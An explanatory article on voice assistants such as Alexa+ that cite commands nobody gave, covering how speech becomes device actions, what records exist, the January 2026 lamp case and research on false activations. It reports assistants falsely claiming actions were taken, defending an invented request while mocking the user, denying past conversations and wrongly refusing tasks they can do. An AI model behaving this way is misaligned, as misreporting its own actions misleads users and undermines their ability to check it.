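# Voice assistants that cite commands nobody gave, and defend them

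## How a voice assistant turns speech into action, and what it records

A voice assistant is software that answers or carries out spoken requests, usually through a loudspeaker with built-in microphones. Amazon launched its assistant, Alexa, in 2014, and people use it mainly for small household jobs such as timers, music and lights. Amazon (2025) reports over 600 million Alexa devices. In 2025 Amazon and Google began to replace the software behind their assistants with large language models, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Amazon's new version is Alexa+, and Google's is Gemini for Home, which reached its first American households on October 28, 2025, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Both are generative voice assistants, meaning that a language model determines what they say and do.

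The new software brought a fault in which an assistant does something, such as switching on a lamp, and then, when its owner asks why, cites a request the owner never made. In January 2026 an Alexa+ user reported that the assistant stood by this explanation even after it had found no such command in its log. A fabricated request is one that an assistant cites as its reason although no user made it. Knowing how an assistant turns speech into action, and which steps leave a record, helps explain how a fabricated request can arise.

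### From a spoken command to a lit lamp

Take someone with an Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, who says "Alexa, turn on the bedroom light".

Until then, the speaker only compares the sound in the room with the acoustic pattern of its wake word. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the device stores no audio and sends none to Amazon's servers unless it finds a match or somebody presses a button. After a match, it starts streaming audio and shows a light or plays a tone. The servers, which have more computing power, check for the wake word again and end the stream if they do not find it. Sometimes another sound passes these checks, such as the name "Alex" or an "Alexa" from the television. Amazon calls this a false wake; it is also called a false activation.

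Alexa+ does not always need the wake word. Follow Up Mode, which is on by default for customers who join Alexa+, keeps the device listening after a reply. Amazon warns that Alexa may then mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a new request.

The device sends a recording of the rest of the sentence to Amazon's cloud, where a speech recogniser transcribes it. The transcript is a guess, and the recogniser can mistake one word for another or write down words that nobody said (researchers call these transcription hallucinations). If it writes "bathroom" for "bedroom", every later step can work correctly and the light can still come on in the wrong room.

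The language model handles the next step. Luu Tran, an Amazon engineer, explained in a talk about building this part of Alexa+ that the model first picks an "expert", Amazon's name for a bundle of software and instructions for one type of task. It then picks one of the expert's functions, then the parameters that function needs, then their values. For the bedroom light, these choices would be the smart-home expert, the function for switching something on, and one particular lamp. This account comes from a machine-made transcript that Kazuya posted in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, so the wording may be slightly off.

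The model can only pick the right lamp if it has a list of the lamps in the house. The harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its instructions and keeps its records, supplies that list. Tran thought choosing the expert was probably the hardest and most important step, because a mistake there is so difficult to fix later. To save time, the system can also start acting on a small, fast model's guess while a larger model is still computing, and discard the guess if the two disagree. He added that this is safe only with functions that do no harm or that the system can undo.

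These choices produce a tool call, a structured instruction from the model to other software. Amazon calls the instruction a "directive" when it is for a smart-home device. In an example from Amazon's guide for device makers, a directive for a kitchen light names the operation and the device, and carries information that authenticates the customer. It goes to a small program written by the light's maker, which passes the order on to the light and sends back a message about whether it worked. Amazon's specification for on-off commands treats a success message as confirmation that the device carried out the directive. Alexa uses the message to compose its spoken reply.

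Each step can leave a record, but not everyone can read it:

| Step | What it leaves behind | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word | A light or tone while the device streams sound | Anyone in the room at that moment |
| Recording | An audio file in the voice history | The user; Amazon, whose staff review a very small sample |
| Transcript | A text in the voice history | The user; Amazon; the model, which works from it |
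| Tool call | A directive to the lamp maker's program | Amazon; the lamp's maker; the model later on, if the harness keeps it in the input |
| Device | A success or failure message, a report of the lamp's new state, any logs the maker chose to keep | Amazon and the lamp's maker; the user sees the current state in the app |
| Spoken reply | A text in the voice history | The user; Amazon; the model later on, if the harness keeps it in the input |

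The voice history is the list of recordings and transcripts that the provider keeps and the user can open. Amazon's version, Review Alexa History, also shows Alexa's responses. Google's similar page, Home History, shows past commands and questions. A user who doubts what an assistant says happened will probably check the voice history first.

However, the list can be incomplete. A customer can set a routine (a stored automation) to run when an Echo detects a sound such as snoring or coughing. Amazon stores no audio for that feature, so if the routine turns on a lamp, there is no recording of the sound that triggered it. Some Echo devices can switch lights while the internet connection is down, but the recording appears in the history only after the connection returns. Customers can also delete entries. If they tell Amazon to save no recordings, it keeps only the transcripts, for 30 days after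 the last exchange in that conversation. Amazon may keep separate records of the actions Alexa took even after a customer has deleted the recordings and transcripts, so it can sometimes determine what happened when the customer cannot.

The records at the lamp's end can show that the lamp went on, but they are vague about what triggered it. In an example from Amazon's *Implement Smart Home Add-on Code*, a customer taps a control in the Alexa app, and the tap produces a TurnOn directive, just as a spoken command does. After any change of state, the maker's software should send Alexa a report with one of four causes: the maker's own app, physical contact with the device, a periodic check, or "voice interaction". Amazon defines "voice interaction" as any interaction between a user and Alexa, and its own example includes switching off a light in the Alexa app. An entry with that label can therefore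 come from a person who said nothing. There is no separate cause for a routine or a timer.

There may be no record of why the model chose as it did. Developers can make a language model write out its reasoning before it acts, and Tran recommended this for finding bugs. He advised against leaving it on in a running product, because generating text is slow and customers expect the light to respond almost immediately. A system that follows his advice produces a tool call but no written reasons for it that anyone could look up.

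### Fixed commands and Alexa+

The older Alexa had much less room to make things up. According to Amazon Science's *With New Data Representation Scheme, Alexa Can Better Match Skills*, software assigned each request to a domain, such as music or weather, and then to an intent within that domain, such as playing a song. Finally, it labelled individual words as slots, so in a request for a song by Drake, "Drake" filled the artist slot. "Turn on the bedroom light" fits the same scheme, with an intent to switch something on and a slot for the device.

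This sorting sometimes went wrong. In the researchers' test, a system that chose which of thousands of add-on programs should handle a request was correct 90% of the time using raw text and 94% of the time using their improved method. A wrong choice sent the request to the wrong program, but it did not produce a new sentence about what the customer had supposedly wanted.

The old Alexa required developers to anticipate exact phrases and customers to remember them, according to *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer. Its answers were also prewritten. In Automated's podcast interview *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026), Rausch, Amazon's vice president for Alexa, recalled a rules-based system with a database of jokes and responses that comedy writers helped to fill.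 When Alexa had no answer, it said so.

Rausch described Alexa+ as a complete rebuild that took 18 months and now uses more than 70 models. According to Amazon's technical account of the launch, a router sends each request to the model that suits it best, and the candidates include Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. The models can also make several tool calls in a row, so a user can book a restaurant table and text a friend about it with one sentence. Amazon acknowledged in the same account that language models are unpredictable and sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent statements with no basis in fact, and that this is unacceptable in a system that controls devices in people's homes. To address this, Amazon used grounding, which means giving the model outside information to write from.

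The part of the process that controls the lamp seems to have changed far less. Amazon's engineers had to add the language models without breaking the integrations that customers already used, and Amazon still lists "Alexa, turn on the light" among the phrases that Alexa converts into a directive. The new parts mostly interpret the request and write the reply.

Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Amazon's Alexa AI, said in Kazuya's transcript that Alexa+ should understand a remark like "it looks dark in here" as a person would, by looking for the light switch. This is convenient, but it makes it less clear what counts as a request. If a user mutters about the dark and later denies asking for light, they are right about what they said, but the assistant would not be clearly wrong to say they had made a request.

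The other choice is a principle that Rausch called "no dead ends", which holds that Alexa+ should always have something helpful to offer and should be an expert on itself. His examples concern settings and abilities, such as how to get the old voice back, and he did not claim that Alexa+ can explain its past actions. Still, training an assistant never to leave the customer without an answer probably makes it say "I have no record of why that happened" less often than it should.

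### Context, role labels and the question "why?"

A language model writes by continuing a text. The text it continues is its context, which is all the text the model receives when it writes its next reply. From the context the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. For a reply that consists of the tokens w1, w2, w3 and so on:

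P(reply | context) = P(w1 | context) × P(w2 | context, w1) × P(w3 | context, w1, w2) × …

Everything to the right of the bars is text. Training shaped the probabilities, but it ended before anyone used this lamp. A switch press or a routine that ran last night can affect the reply only if a program has written it into the context.

A voice assistant's context would typically hold standing instructions, a list of the functions the model can call, some facts about the household, parts of earlier conversations and the newest transcript. Tran's team found that including a list of the household's lights helped with requests about lights but made Alexa+ less accurate when the customer wanted music. The engineers had to work out by trial what to include for each kind of request, and they considered earlier conversations as part of this. The record of an earlier action can therefore be missing from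 the context simply because it seldom helps.

All of this reaches the model as one run of text, so role labels mark each message as coming from the user, the assistant or the system (the developer's standing instructions). Training teaches the model to treat messages differently according to their labels. But the labels are also part of the text, and they are only as reliable as the software that inserts them. If a harness gives the user's label to everything the recogniser transcribes, a line of dialogue from a film gets that label too. A model can also generate text in the same format, so that its own output contains a passage that looks like a message from the user. Amazon's engineers did not explain in their talk how Alexa+ marks roles.

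Now the owner asks, "Why did you turn on the light?" Answering is a new writing task for the model, with a new context. Making the tool call ten minutes earlier did not change the model, so it cannot answer from memory as a person would. What it can report depends on the harness, which might include the earlier transcript and the tool call in the context. The harness might also give the model a function for searching the event log, where ordinary software records what happened, when, and what triggered it. With either source, the model has a record to answer from, although it may still misread or disregard it.

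If the harness does neither, the context contains little about the event beyond the question, which already presupposes that the assistant turned on the light. Assistants usually turn on lights because somebody asked, so "Because you asked me to" is a likely continuation, whether or not anybody asked.

When a user asks Alexa+ why it did something, the router may send the question to a different model from the one that made the tool call. Some requests don't need a language model at all. Tran thought one would be overkill for "Alexa, stop", for example. A model's account of why it did something is a self-explanation, and whether it matches the real causes has to be tested by experiment.

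### Confabulation, and three things that look alike

Confabulation is a false account, given without intent to deceive, that fills a gap in what the speaker knows about its own past or reasons. The word comes from neurology and psychiatry. Around 1900, physicians used it for the false accounts given by patients with severe memory loss, many of whom had Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. A patient who had not left the ward for weeks might describe in detail a walk into town the day before, and believe it had happened.

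Confabulation differs from lying because the speaker believes what he says. It differs from an ordinary factual error, such as giving the wrong boiling point for alcohol, because it is about the speaker's own actions. Applied to software, the term describes a plausible story given where there should be a record or an admission of ignorance. It does not imply that a model has beliefs, or a memory that illness could damage. The comparison is even a little generous to the assistant, because the patient could once remember what he had done that day.

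Not every false "you asked me to" is a confabulation, though. An owner who hears that sentence cannot tell from the words alone what lies behind it, and there are three main possibilities:

- The system misheard. Somebody spoke, or the television did, and the recogniser or the model took a command from it. The voice history should then hold a recording, with a transcript that explains the action. The reply is a faithful report of a faulty reading.
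- The action had another cause, such as a routine, a tap in an app, another member of the household or a technical fault. There is no matching speech in the voice history, and any trace lies in the settings, in the report from the device or in the maker's logs.
- The model made up the request afterwards. The request appears nowhere before the reply that cites it.

If the model invented a request after the lamp came on, that request cannot have switched it on, and the real cause still has to be found. For instance, a routine may have turned on the lamp at dusk, and the model may have made up the request an hour later, when the owner asked about it. Finding the routine would explain the light but not the false account. The most direct evidence would be the context from which the model wrote its reply, because it would show whether the model had a command to cite. The user can open the voice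 history, but the harness that assembles the context runs on the provider's side.

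## The Alexa+ light case and other reports from homes

The best-known report of a possible fabricated request comes from the Reddit user Marslauncher, who posted a conversation with Alexa+ in January 2026. The post appeared in r/amazonecho, a forum for owners of Echo speakers, under the title "What the actual eff Amazon?". The timing probably helped it spread. Ticong (2026) reported on January 16, in *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, that Amazon had started switching some members of Prime, its paid subscription programme, to Alexa+ without asking them first. Many people were therefore trying the new assistant for the first time, and some had never wanted it.

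Most of what outsiders know about the conversation comes from three articles about the post: Android Authority's *Alexa Plus attempts to gaslight user while turning the snark dial up*, TechRadar's *‘Maybe you’re developing a case of selective hearing’* and, in French, Phonandroid's *« Ça arrive même aux meilleurs »*. They quote different lines, so the order of a few replies is uncertain.

### The conversation

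After a smart lamp came on, Marslauncher asked Alexa+ who had turned it on, according to Phonandroid, or why the assistant had turned it on, according to Android Authority. The difference matters a little, because the second question assumes the assistant was responsible. In both versions, Alexa+ replied that it had acted on the user's request.

Marslauncher objected that nobody had asked for the light. Alexa+ answered that "sometimes we all have selective memory" and that it happens to the best of us. When Marslauncher insisted, Alexa+ dismissed this as the classic "it wasn't me" defence and described its own memory as digital but fairly reliable about recent events. Phonandroid gives that reply only in French translation. The "selective hearing" line in TechRadar's headline apparently also comes from this part of the conversation.

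Marslauncher then asked Alexa+ to play back the request, a sensible test because Amazon normally keeps recordings of spoken commands. According to TechRadar, Alexa+ replied, "I don't see any recent voice commands in my activity log", and said this covered the last few minutes.

Alexa+ stood by its explanation. In the reply Android Authority quotes, it said "the conversation history" showed a request to turn on "the master light at 8:38 PM", but acknowledged that this request was "not appearing in my routine logs". Marslauncher had to tell it twice to drop the attitude and answer plainly. The light eventually went off.

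### Three names for the records

Android Authority concluded that the assistant had apparently hallucinated a command and falsely claimed the user had given it. This may be right, but it doesn't distinguish between two possibilities. The assistant could have turned on the lamp because of a faulty transcript and later reported that transcript, or the model could have made up the request only when Marslauncher asked about the light.

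The assistant's statements about its records do not settle which of these happened. It used three names: an activity log, routine logs and the conversation history. The statements could be compatible, although the conversation history appears to contradict the other two. The articles do not give the time of the conversation. If Marslauncher asked at nine o'clock, a command from 8:38 would be too old to appear among the commands of the last few minutes. The missing entry in the routine logs may not mean much either, since a log of routines would have no obvious reason to contain a one-off spoken request.

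"The conversation history" is the hardest of the three to interpret. It could mean the voice history that customers can open in the app, in which case Marslauncher could have looked for an entry at 8:38. It could also mean the model's context, which by then probably contained several replies in which the assistant said the user had asked for the light. If the model treated those replies as evidence, it would have been citing its own earlier claims. Transcripts from coding agents show a related mix-up between the assistant's words and the user's.

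The names may also not correspond to any real records. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the reviewer David Pogue, writing as pogueman, describes asking Alexa+ how to see a history of his commands. It told him to tap More, then Activity, then Voice History in the Alexa app. None of those buttons existed, and the history was actually under Chats in the menu. Alexa+ was wrong about where to find the history, so its description of what the history contains needs checking too.

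The exact time makes the claim sound as if it came from a record, and it may have, because software often attaches times to messages. But a language model can generate a plausible time as easily as a plausible request, especially if its context includes the current time. Only the recorded entry, or proof that there was none, would show which happened.

### Explanations that remain possible

The simplest innocent explanation is that the Echo picked up speech not meant for it, from a television or from someone else in the room. Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?*, a test from June 2026, describes a similar case. The reviewer set a cooking timer and went on talking with his parents. A few minutes later Alexa said something nobody paid attention to, and he then found that the timer was gone. He blamed Follow Up Mode, which had left the device listening, and guessed that Alexa had taken part of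 the conversation as an instruction to cancel. He did not report checking the recordings, so his guess is unconfirmed, but it shows how a person can be sure they gave no command when the system received one.

Somebody might also have remarked that the room was dark. Alexa+ is supposed to act on such remarks, and Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+* gives "It's dark in this room" as an example. A Consumer Reports reviewer found that mentioning how damp the bathroom was turned on the exhaust fan. He liked this feature, but someone who had forgotten making such a remark would be puzzled by the result.

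Another member of the household might have asked for the light. Marslauncher told Alexa+ that nobody had, but could have missed a request made in another room or through the app.

In all of these cases, the conversation history could contain a real entry, and the assistant's last answer would be at least partly right. A routine or a technical fault would leave no such entry, and the assistant's claim that someone made a request would be false.

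None of the three articles mentions anyone checking the voice history in the app, the household's routines or the lamp maker's records. Marslauncher does not seem to have published a follow-up, and Amazon does not seem to have commented. Nobody outside Amazon and the household has confirmed what either of the conflicting records contained.

It is still reasonable to think that Alexa+ made up the request. It could not produce the recording, and it moved from one record to another without changing its conclusion. But these facts concern its explanation and are little help in determining why the lamp behaved as it did. Finding a misheard command could explain the lamp's behavior, but would not show that the 8:38 entry was real.

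### Where the sarcasm came from

The light case happened about seven weeks before Amazon released Sassy, a selectable Alexa+ personality that offers sarcasm and censored swearing, so Marslauncher had presumably not switched it on. Sassy came out on March 12, 2026, according to Android Authority's *Alexa Plus just got an 'unfiltered' personality* (2026). The first three selectable styles, Brief, Chill and Sweet, also arrived after the light case, on February 25, according to Android Authority's *You can now set Alexa Plus to get right to the point* (2026).

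Sassy is also hard to turn on by accident. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Alexa+ gets a new adults-only “Sassy” mode* reports that users see a warning about explicit language and, on iPhones, may have to pass an identity check such as Face ID. So the tone in January must have come from somewhere else.

The likely source is Alexa+'s default tone. Del Rey (2025), in *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, described a similar experience from the early-access period, half a year before the light case. Alexa+ had told him to unplug his Echo and plug it in again to fix a music problem. When he sounded astonished, it answered, in his summary, that this was his problem and not Alexa's. He asked Panos Panay, the head of Amazon's devices division, about the exchange, and Panay told him, "We're testing a few of the boundaries." Panay thought an assistant should have a little personality,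 but considered how much to be an open question. His remark about testing is consistent with some customers getting a sharper version than others.

The sarcasm and the false account are separate problems. Amazon says the current styles change the assistant's tone but not its capabilities, and a polite assistant could also cite a request that nobody made. But the sarcasm made the light case more objectionable, because Alexa+ responded to a reasonable request for evidence by mocking the user's memory. Several headlines called this gaslighting, which means deliberately making people doubt their own memory or judgement. The published replies could well have that effect, but they give no evidence that anything in the system was aimed at producing it.

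The sarcasm also makes the reaction on Reddit hard to interpret. TechRadar reported a swarm of replies from people with similar experiences, but found that the attitude bothered most of them more than the false commands did. The one reply it quotes at length comes from someone who complained that "she argues with me like this over cooking timers". Alexa+ had been adding judgemental remarks about the cooking, promised to stop and then carried on, but it hadn't invented a request. It is therefore unclear how many people in the thread had experienced what Marslauncher described.

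### False accounts that users could check

In other homes, Alexa+ has made false statements about its own actions that were much easier to test. Del Rey asked for music from Spotify, and Alexa+ told him it was playing. He heard nothing, and the older Echo downstairs, where he thought it might be playing, was silent too. He later asked Alexa+ to speak more slowly so that he could take notes. For several minutes it claimed to have made each change he asked for, while its speech changed sharply in the opposite direction. He could hear that these claims were false without checking a log.

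Pogue's review, from the summer of 2026, offers more evidence because he filmed the session. He gave Alexa+ 135 tasks, and it got about half right. When he asked for the Dave Brubeck recording of "Take Five", it twice played other pieces, and each time he complained, it announced the right one. The last attempt produced only a blank screen and 23 seconds of silence. When Pogue asked whether it had crashed, Alexa+ said it was running fine and the song should be playing.

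After hours of troubleshooting, Pogue found that Alexa+ had his Spotify account listed as a free one, which does not allow requests for individual songs. Reconnecting the account fixed the problem. Alexa+ had never mentioned the account type, and its statements about what was playing were false.

He also asked for a playlist of opening numbers from Broadway musicals. Alexa+ said it had created a new one, then played the finale of *Company*. The playlist feature worked only with Amazon Music, and he was using Spotify. This is similar to the light case because the assistant described a specific action it had apparently not taken. Unlike in the light case, Alexa+ agreed at once when he pointed out the mistake.

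This happened several times in his test. Alexa+ gave a price for a laptop that contradicted the one on the screen, and it acknowledged the mismatch after he pressed it. So Alexa+ does not always defend a false account. Pogue had the evidence in front of him, whereas Marslauncher was trying to show that nobody had made a request, which is harder. Experiments would be needed to tell whether this difference explains the behaviour, because the two conversations differ in too many other ways.

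An assistant can also deny something that happened. In *24 hours with Alexa Plus*, published by The Verge in July 2025, the reviewer Pattison Tuohy described cooking salmon tacos with Alexa+. It found the recipe, read out the steps, answered questions about spices and set a timer for the fish. It sometimes lost the recipe when she had not spoken to it for a few minutes, but she could usually get it back by asking. Once, however, it told her they had not had any conversations about salmon tacos that day.

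The facts here are in little doubt, since she had just been cooking from the recipe. The app also let her reopen a conversation she had started on an Echo, although she does not mention looking this one up. Amazon promises in *Conversations with Alexa+* that Alexa can remember details from earlier communications when a customer specifically asks. Her experience suggests that this did not always work in the early version.

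The harness may have dropped the recipe conversation from the model's context, which could explain the denial, since the model would have had no text about tacos to continue from. It would have been more careful to say that it could not find the conversation than to deny that it had happened. In the light case, by contrast, Alexa+ kept asserting that an event had happened after failing to find it in one of its records.

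The old Alexa had this problem too. Pattison Tuohy recalled that it would close a recipe while she was cooking and then respond as if it had never heard of the recipe. Even without a language model, a failure to retrieve something can look like a denial. Alexa+ can state the denial in a fluent sentence about the whole day, which makes it sound better supported.

### Odd sounds and a denied ability

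In June 2026 a Reddit user called Organic_Help7007 reported asking Alexa+ to count to 40 with two five-year-olds at bedtime and hearing the speaker breathe audibly and make guttural noises between the numbers. The user posted a video, which Android Authority's *Alexa is scaring the heck out of one family* describes as several clips joined together. The article adds that the user claimed to have reproduced the sounds at least ten times. When the user asked about the sounds, Alexa+ attributed them to something in its environment.

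The user checked a second Echo in a different room, and it made the same sounds, according to TechRadar's *¿Tu Amazon Echo está embrujado?*. This counts against a cause in the first room, such as a noisy appliance or a fault in one speaker. It doesn't rule out something the two devices shared, like the customer's account or settings. TechRadar thought a bug in Alexa+ was almost certain, perhaps because the new voice is meant to be more expressive than the old one.

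Nobody at Android Authority could reproduce the sounds. One other person in the Reddit thread described a similar problem, and Android Authority had asked Amazon for comment when it published. The assistant's explanation therefore looks doubtful, but the true cause is unknown. The fault is better supported than the light case because there is a recording of it. The evidence that the assistant gave this explanation is mostly the user's report.

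People complained about unexplained sounds long before Alexa+. Fortune (2018) collected posts from people whose Echos had started laughing, in one case with nobody in the room. In October 2026, *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Alexa had got stuck repeating "la" for several minutes in a number of homes. Neither report includes an invented explanation from the assistant. An assistant can therefore make a sound or act without being asked and not invent an explanation, so the two problems may have different causes.

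Google's assistant has made a related error. On January 22, 2026, Android Authority's *You might need to argue with Gemini to get it to work* reported that a user, SnackShackit, had asked Gemini for Home to play white noise. Gemini replied that it could not do this and could only broadcast messages. The user encouraged it to try, and it played white noise.

The second response disproved the first, so no log is needed to show the error. This case is a weaker parallel to the light because it concerns an ability, not a past action. Alexa+ has made the same kind of mistake. Pattison Tuohy had a routine that started her coffee machine. Alexa+ told her that it could not make coffee, but it ran the routine when she asked for it by name. On another occasion it told her that it could not run routines on demand.

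A voice assistant can misstate its abilities because the list of functions in the model's context is incomplete, because the model chooses the wrong function from that list, or because it draws on what it learned in training about assistants in general. Rephrasing the request can lead the model to choose differently.

### The limits of user reports

These reports are good evidence that generative voice assistants give false accounts of themselves. A few well-documented cases are enough to show this, and Pogue's film and the first-hand reviews by Del Rey and Pattison Tuohy provide them. The evidence that an assistant invents a user's request and defends it is weaker. In the light case, it depends on one conversation, and whether anyone gave a command is unverified.

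A search may turn up a dozen pages about Alexa+ and gaslighting that describe only a handful of incidents, so the evidence can look stronger than it is. All three articles about the light draw on the same Reddit thread. Tangermann retells Pattison Tuohy's recipe episode in *Amazon’s New AI-Powered Alexa Is a Half-Working Mess*, and TechRadar credits Android Authority for the story about the sounds.

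Reports like these also cannot show how often the behaviour occurs. The number that reach the public depends on several quantities:

published reports = explanations given × share that are false × share of those that users notice × share of those that become public

Outsiders can roughly count the public reports, but they know almost nothing about how many explanations assistants give, how many of those are false, or what share of the false ones is reported. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that assistants explain their actions ten million times in a month and ten false explanations are publicly reported. If one explanation in a hundred is false, there are 100,000 false ones, and one in 10,000 of them was reported. If only one in 100,000 is false, there are 100 false ones, and one in ten was reported. The fault is a thousand times more common in the first case, but readers of the technology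 press would see the same ten reports in both.

The errors also go in both directions. Some people will report a fabrication that did not happen, because they forgot asking for the light or did not know that their partner had asked. Others will accept a false "you asked me to" because it is plausible and the lamp is not important, so they never complain. Reporters prefer the funny and alarming cases, and a forum thread about a sarcastic assistant attracts people who are already annoyed with it.

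Pogue tried 135 tasks, many of them from Amazon's own list of suggestions, so his results have a known total, which the Reddit posts lack. But his figure comes from one reviewer, and it measures how often Alexa+ completed tasks, not how often it gave false explanations of its own actions. Amazon told him that his account did not reflect what most customers experience. Amazon is in a position to know this, but it has an obvious interest in saying so, and its statement gave no error rate.

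Failed attempts to reproduce a fault do not help much either. Notebookcheck's reviewer heard Alexa+ describe a 24-metre-deep lake as only a few metres deep, but when he tried to get a screenshot of the mistake in the app, he got the right answer every time. The software that picks a model's words can produce a different answer on each attempt. The context will also differ from Marslauncher's conversation when someone asks about another lamp in another house.

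Even a genuine, complete screenshot of a conversation usually leaves out the developer's instructions, the results of any log search and the transcript of what the microphone picked up earlier. Two conversations can look identical on screen even though one model had a misheard command in its context and the other did not. A cropped screenshot can also hide an earlier message in which the user asked the assistant to play a role.

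The provider can investigate further. When Pogue sent Amazon his list of Alexa+ faults, its engineers read his entire history with the assistant, with his permission. Amazon then told him it had begun fixing several of the bugs and was looking into others. Amazon has not published a comparable examination of Marslauncher's conversation.

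## How a device can act on a command nobody gave

Nobody outside Amazon can establish what switched on Marslauncher's lamp, but researchers have measured several ways a smart speaker can act without a request. Most of these are older than Alexa+, and they happen before a language model explains anything. Some still affect the explanation, because they leave a command in the record that the model later reads. An assistant that answers "you asked me to" based on such a record is accurately reporting an incorrect record.

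### False activations

In 2020, two research groups published measurements of how often smart speakers mistake another sound for their wake word. Both played television to the speakers and watched for the light that comes on when a speaker is listening.

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of Netflix shows, containing more than a million words of dialogue, to seven speakers in the United States. They played all of it twice there and twice in Britain. Whenever a speaker lit up, they searched the subtitles from 20 seconds before to 20 seconds after, and counted a false activation if the wake word was not there.

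Dubois and colleagues' best-known result, 0.95 false activations an hour, is the highest rate for any combination of speaker and show. It came from an Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. Across all 12 shows in the American tests, Echo Dots with that wake word falsely activated at 53 different points, or about once every two and a half hours of television. Echo Dots with the wake word "Alexa" did so less often. Earlier press reports of up to 19 false activations a day relied on preliminary results, which the researchers replaced after improving their analysis.

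Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, put 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber and attached light sensors to them. Their English material came from 13 sources, including TV series, newscasts and collections of recorded speech, with 24 hours from each. They played everything twice, replayed each suspected trigger ten times, and excluded cases where someone had said the wake word or a similar word such as "Alexander". About 100 false activations remained for "Alexa", or roughly one every three hours of audio. Microsoft's Cortana had almost 200 and Apple's HomePod fewer than ten.

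The two studies disagree sharply about the HomePod. Dubois and colleagues counted 51 false activations in less than half as much audio as Schönherr and colleagues used. Their different treatment of replays may explain part of the gap. Dubois and colleagues counted an activation even if it happened only once, and most of the activations they found recurred in fewer than a quarter of the repetitions. Schönherr and colleagues kept only those that occurred again. An owner who replays a scene and gets no reaction has therefore learned little about what happened the first time.

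Many of the sounds that activated the speakers by mistake resemble the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "commuter" for "Computer". Others are harder to explain, such as "I care about" and "I messed up", which Dubois and colleagues found could activate "Alexa". When they read some of the lines aloud, the speakers did not activate. The actor's voice, the background music and the acoustics of the room probably all contributed to the original activations.

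Sounds other than speech can also activate a voice assistant. A car horn in *The Simpsons* triggered the wake word "Alexa", and a ringing phone in *New Girl* triggered "Amazon". This seems rare, since about six hours of recorded noise without speech or music activated none of the speakers that Schönherr and colleagues tested.

They also examined the software of a first-generation Echo. The software gave each sound a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it matched the wake word, and the speaker normally started listening above 0.57. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or handling a call, so the same mumbled phrase could activate it during a song but not in a quiet room.

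### From activation to action

After a speaker lights up, Amazon's servers check for the wake word again before the system carries out a command such as turning on a lamp. Schönherr and colleagues found that about half of the false activations got past this second check, though the share varied with the wake word. When the servers rejected one, the light went off after a second or two and Alexa did not answer. The voice history could then contain an entry labelled "Audio was not intended for Alexa". A rejected activation is harmless because the history shows that the device listened and the system has no command to carry out.

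If the sound passes both checks, the device still acts only if the transcript of what follows resembles a command. Neither study counted how often it did. Unwanted actions are presumably much rarer than false activations.

Figures from real homes are lower too. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), Mahmood, Wang and Huang placed Echo Dots in the homes of 15 older adults or couples for four weeks. A recorder next to each device started when the Echo's blue light came on and stopped ten seconds after it went off. Among 2,552 exchanges, the researchers found 15 in which Alexa responded when the participant had not meant to activate it, or about one per home over the four weeks.

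This is consistent with the laboratory results. In Schönherr and colleagues' chamber, a loudspeaker played almost continuously about a metre from the devices, which would be rare in a living room. Eleven of the 15 homes also had only one resident, so the Echo had less conversation to pick up. A family with children and a television in the kitchen might get many more accidental activations in a month.

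Participants audibly reacted to only six of the 15 false activations. If people often fail to react, some will discover the result later, perhaps a missing timer or a lamp that is on, and be certain that nobody spoke to the device.

The voice history would usually show what happened. In the study by Dubois and colleagues, the provider's list of recordings matched the camera in 96.4% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the device. Four activations that the camera caught were missing from the list, and for three of them the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio anyway. So an empty history is good but not conclusive evidence that the device did not activate.

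### When the transcript looks genuine

Newer work concentrates on the worst case, in which an accidental activation produces a valid command. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes someone watching television when a line of dialogue happens to sound like the wake word. The recogniser transcribes the line cleanly, with nothing in the text to show that the viewer never spoke, and the assistant acts on it.

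The three Samsung researchers tested whether software could catch such cases. They used 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, 1,309 of which human annotators had marked as unintentional. That share describes their test set, not an ordinary household. A language model used the transcript and information about the sound, the device and the session to estimate whether the user had meant to speak to the assistant. The system blocked a command only if the model's confidence that it was unintentional reached a set threshold.

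With the threshold at 0.90, the model let through 75% of the unintentional commands and blocked 11% of the genuine requests that came with some difficulty, such as background noise or unclear pronunciation. With the threshold lowered to 0.85, it let through 45% of the unintentional commands but blocked 21% of those genuine requests. When the researchers added a memory of earlier mistakes and kept the threshold at 0.90, the model let through 59% of the unintentional commands and blocked 6.5% of the genuine requests.

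This model had no special training for the task, and commercial systems may do better. But it had more information than a language model that sees only the transcript. Once such a line is labeled as the user's, the context of a model that later has to explain what happened with the lamp will contain a request, so "You asked me to" would be consistent with everything the model was given.

Saraswat and colleagues' system also treats a user's "stop" or "I didn't ask you" as a sign that the previous activation was probably a mistake. They call such signals noisy, since people also say "stop" when they have changed their minds. But an assistant designed this way would at least count the user's denial as evidence against its own record.

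#### The dollhouse orders of 2017

In a well-known early case, devices responded to a real wake word that was not meant for them. A San Diego morning show reported that a six-year-old girl in Texas had ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her parents' Echo. According to Hackett (2017), in *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy*, the anchor Jim Patton then said, "I love that little girl saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'" Echos in viewers' homes processed his remark as an order.

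Later accounts exaggerate the story. The station knew of "a handful" of people whose devices had tried to buy a dollhouse, and Patton did not think any purchase had gone through. Amazon had turned on voice purchasing by default, and the devices did not distinguish one voice from another.

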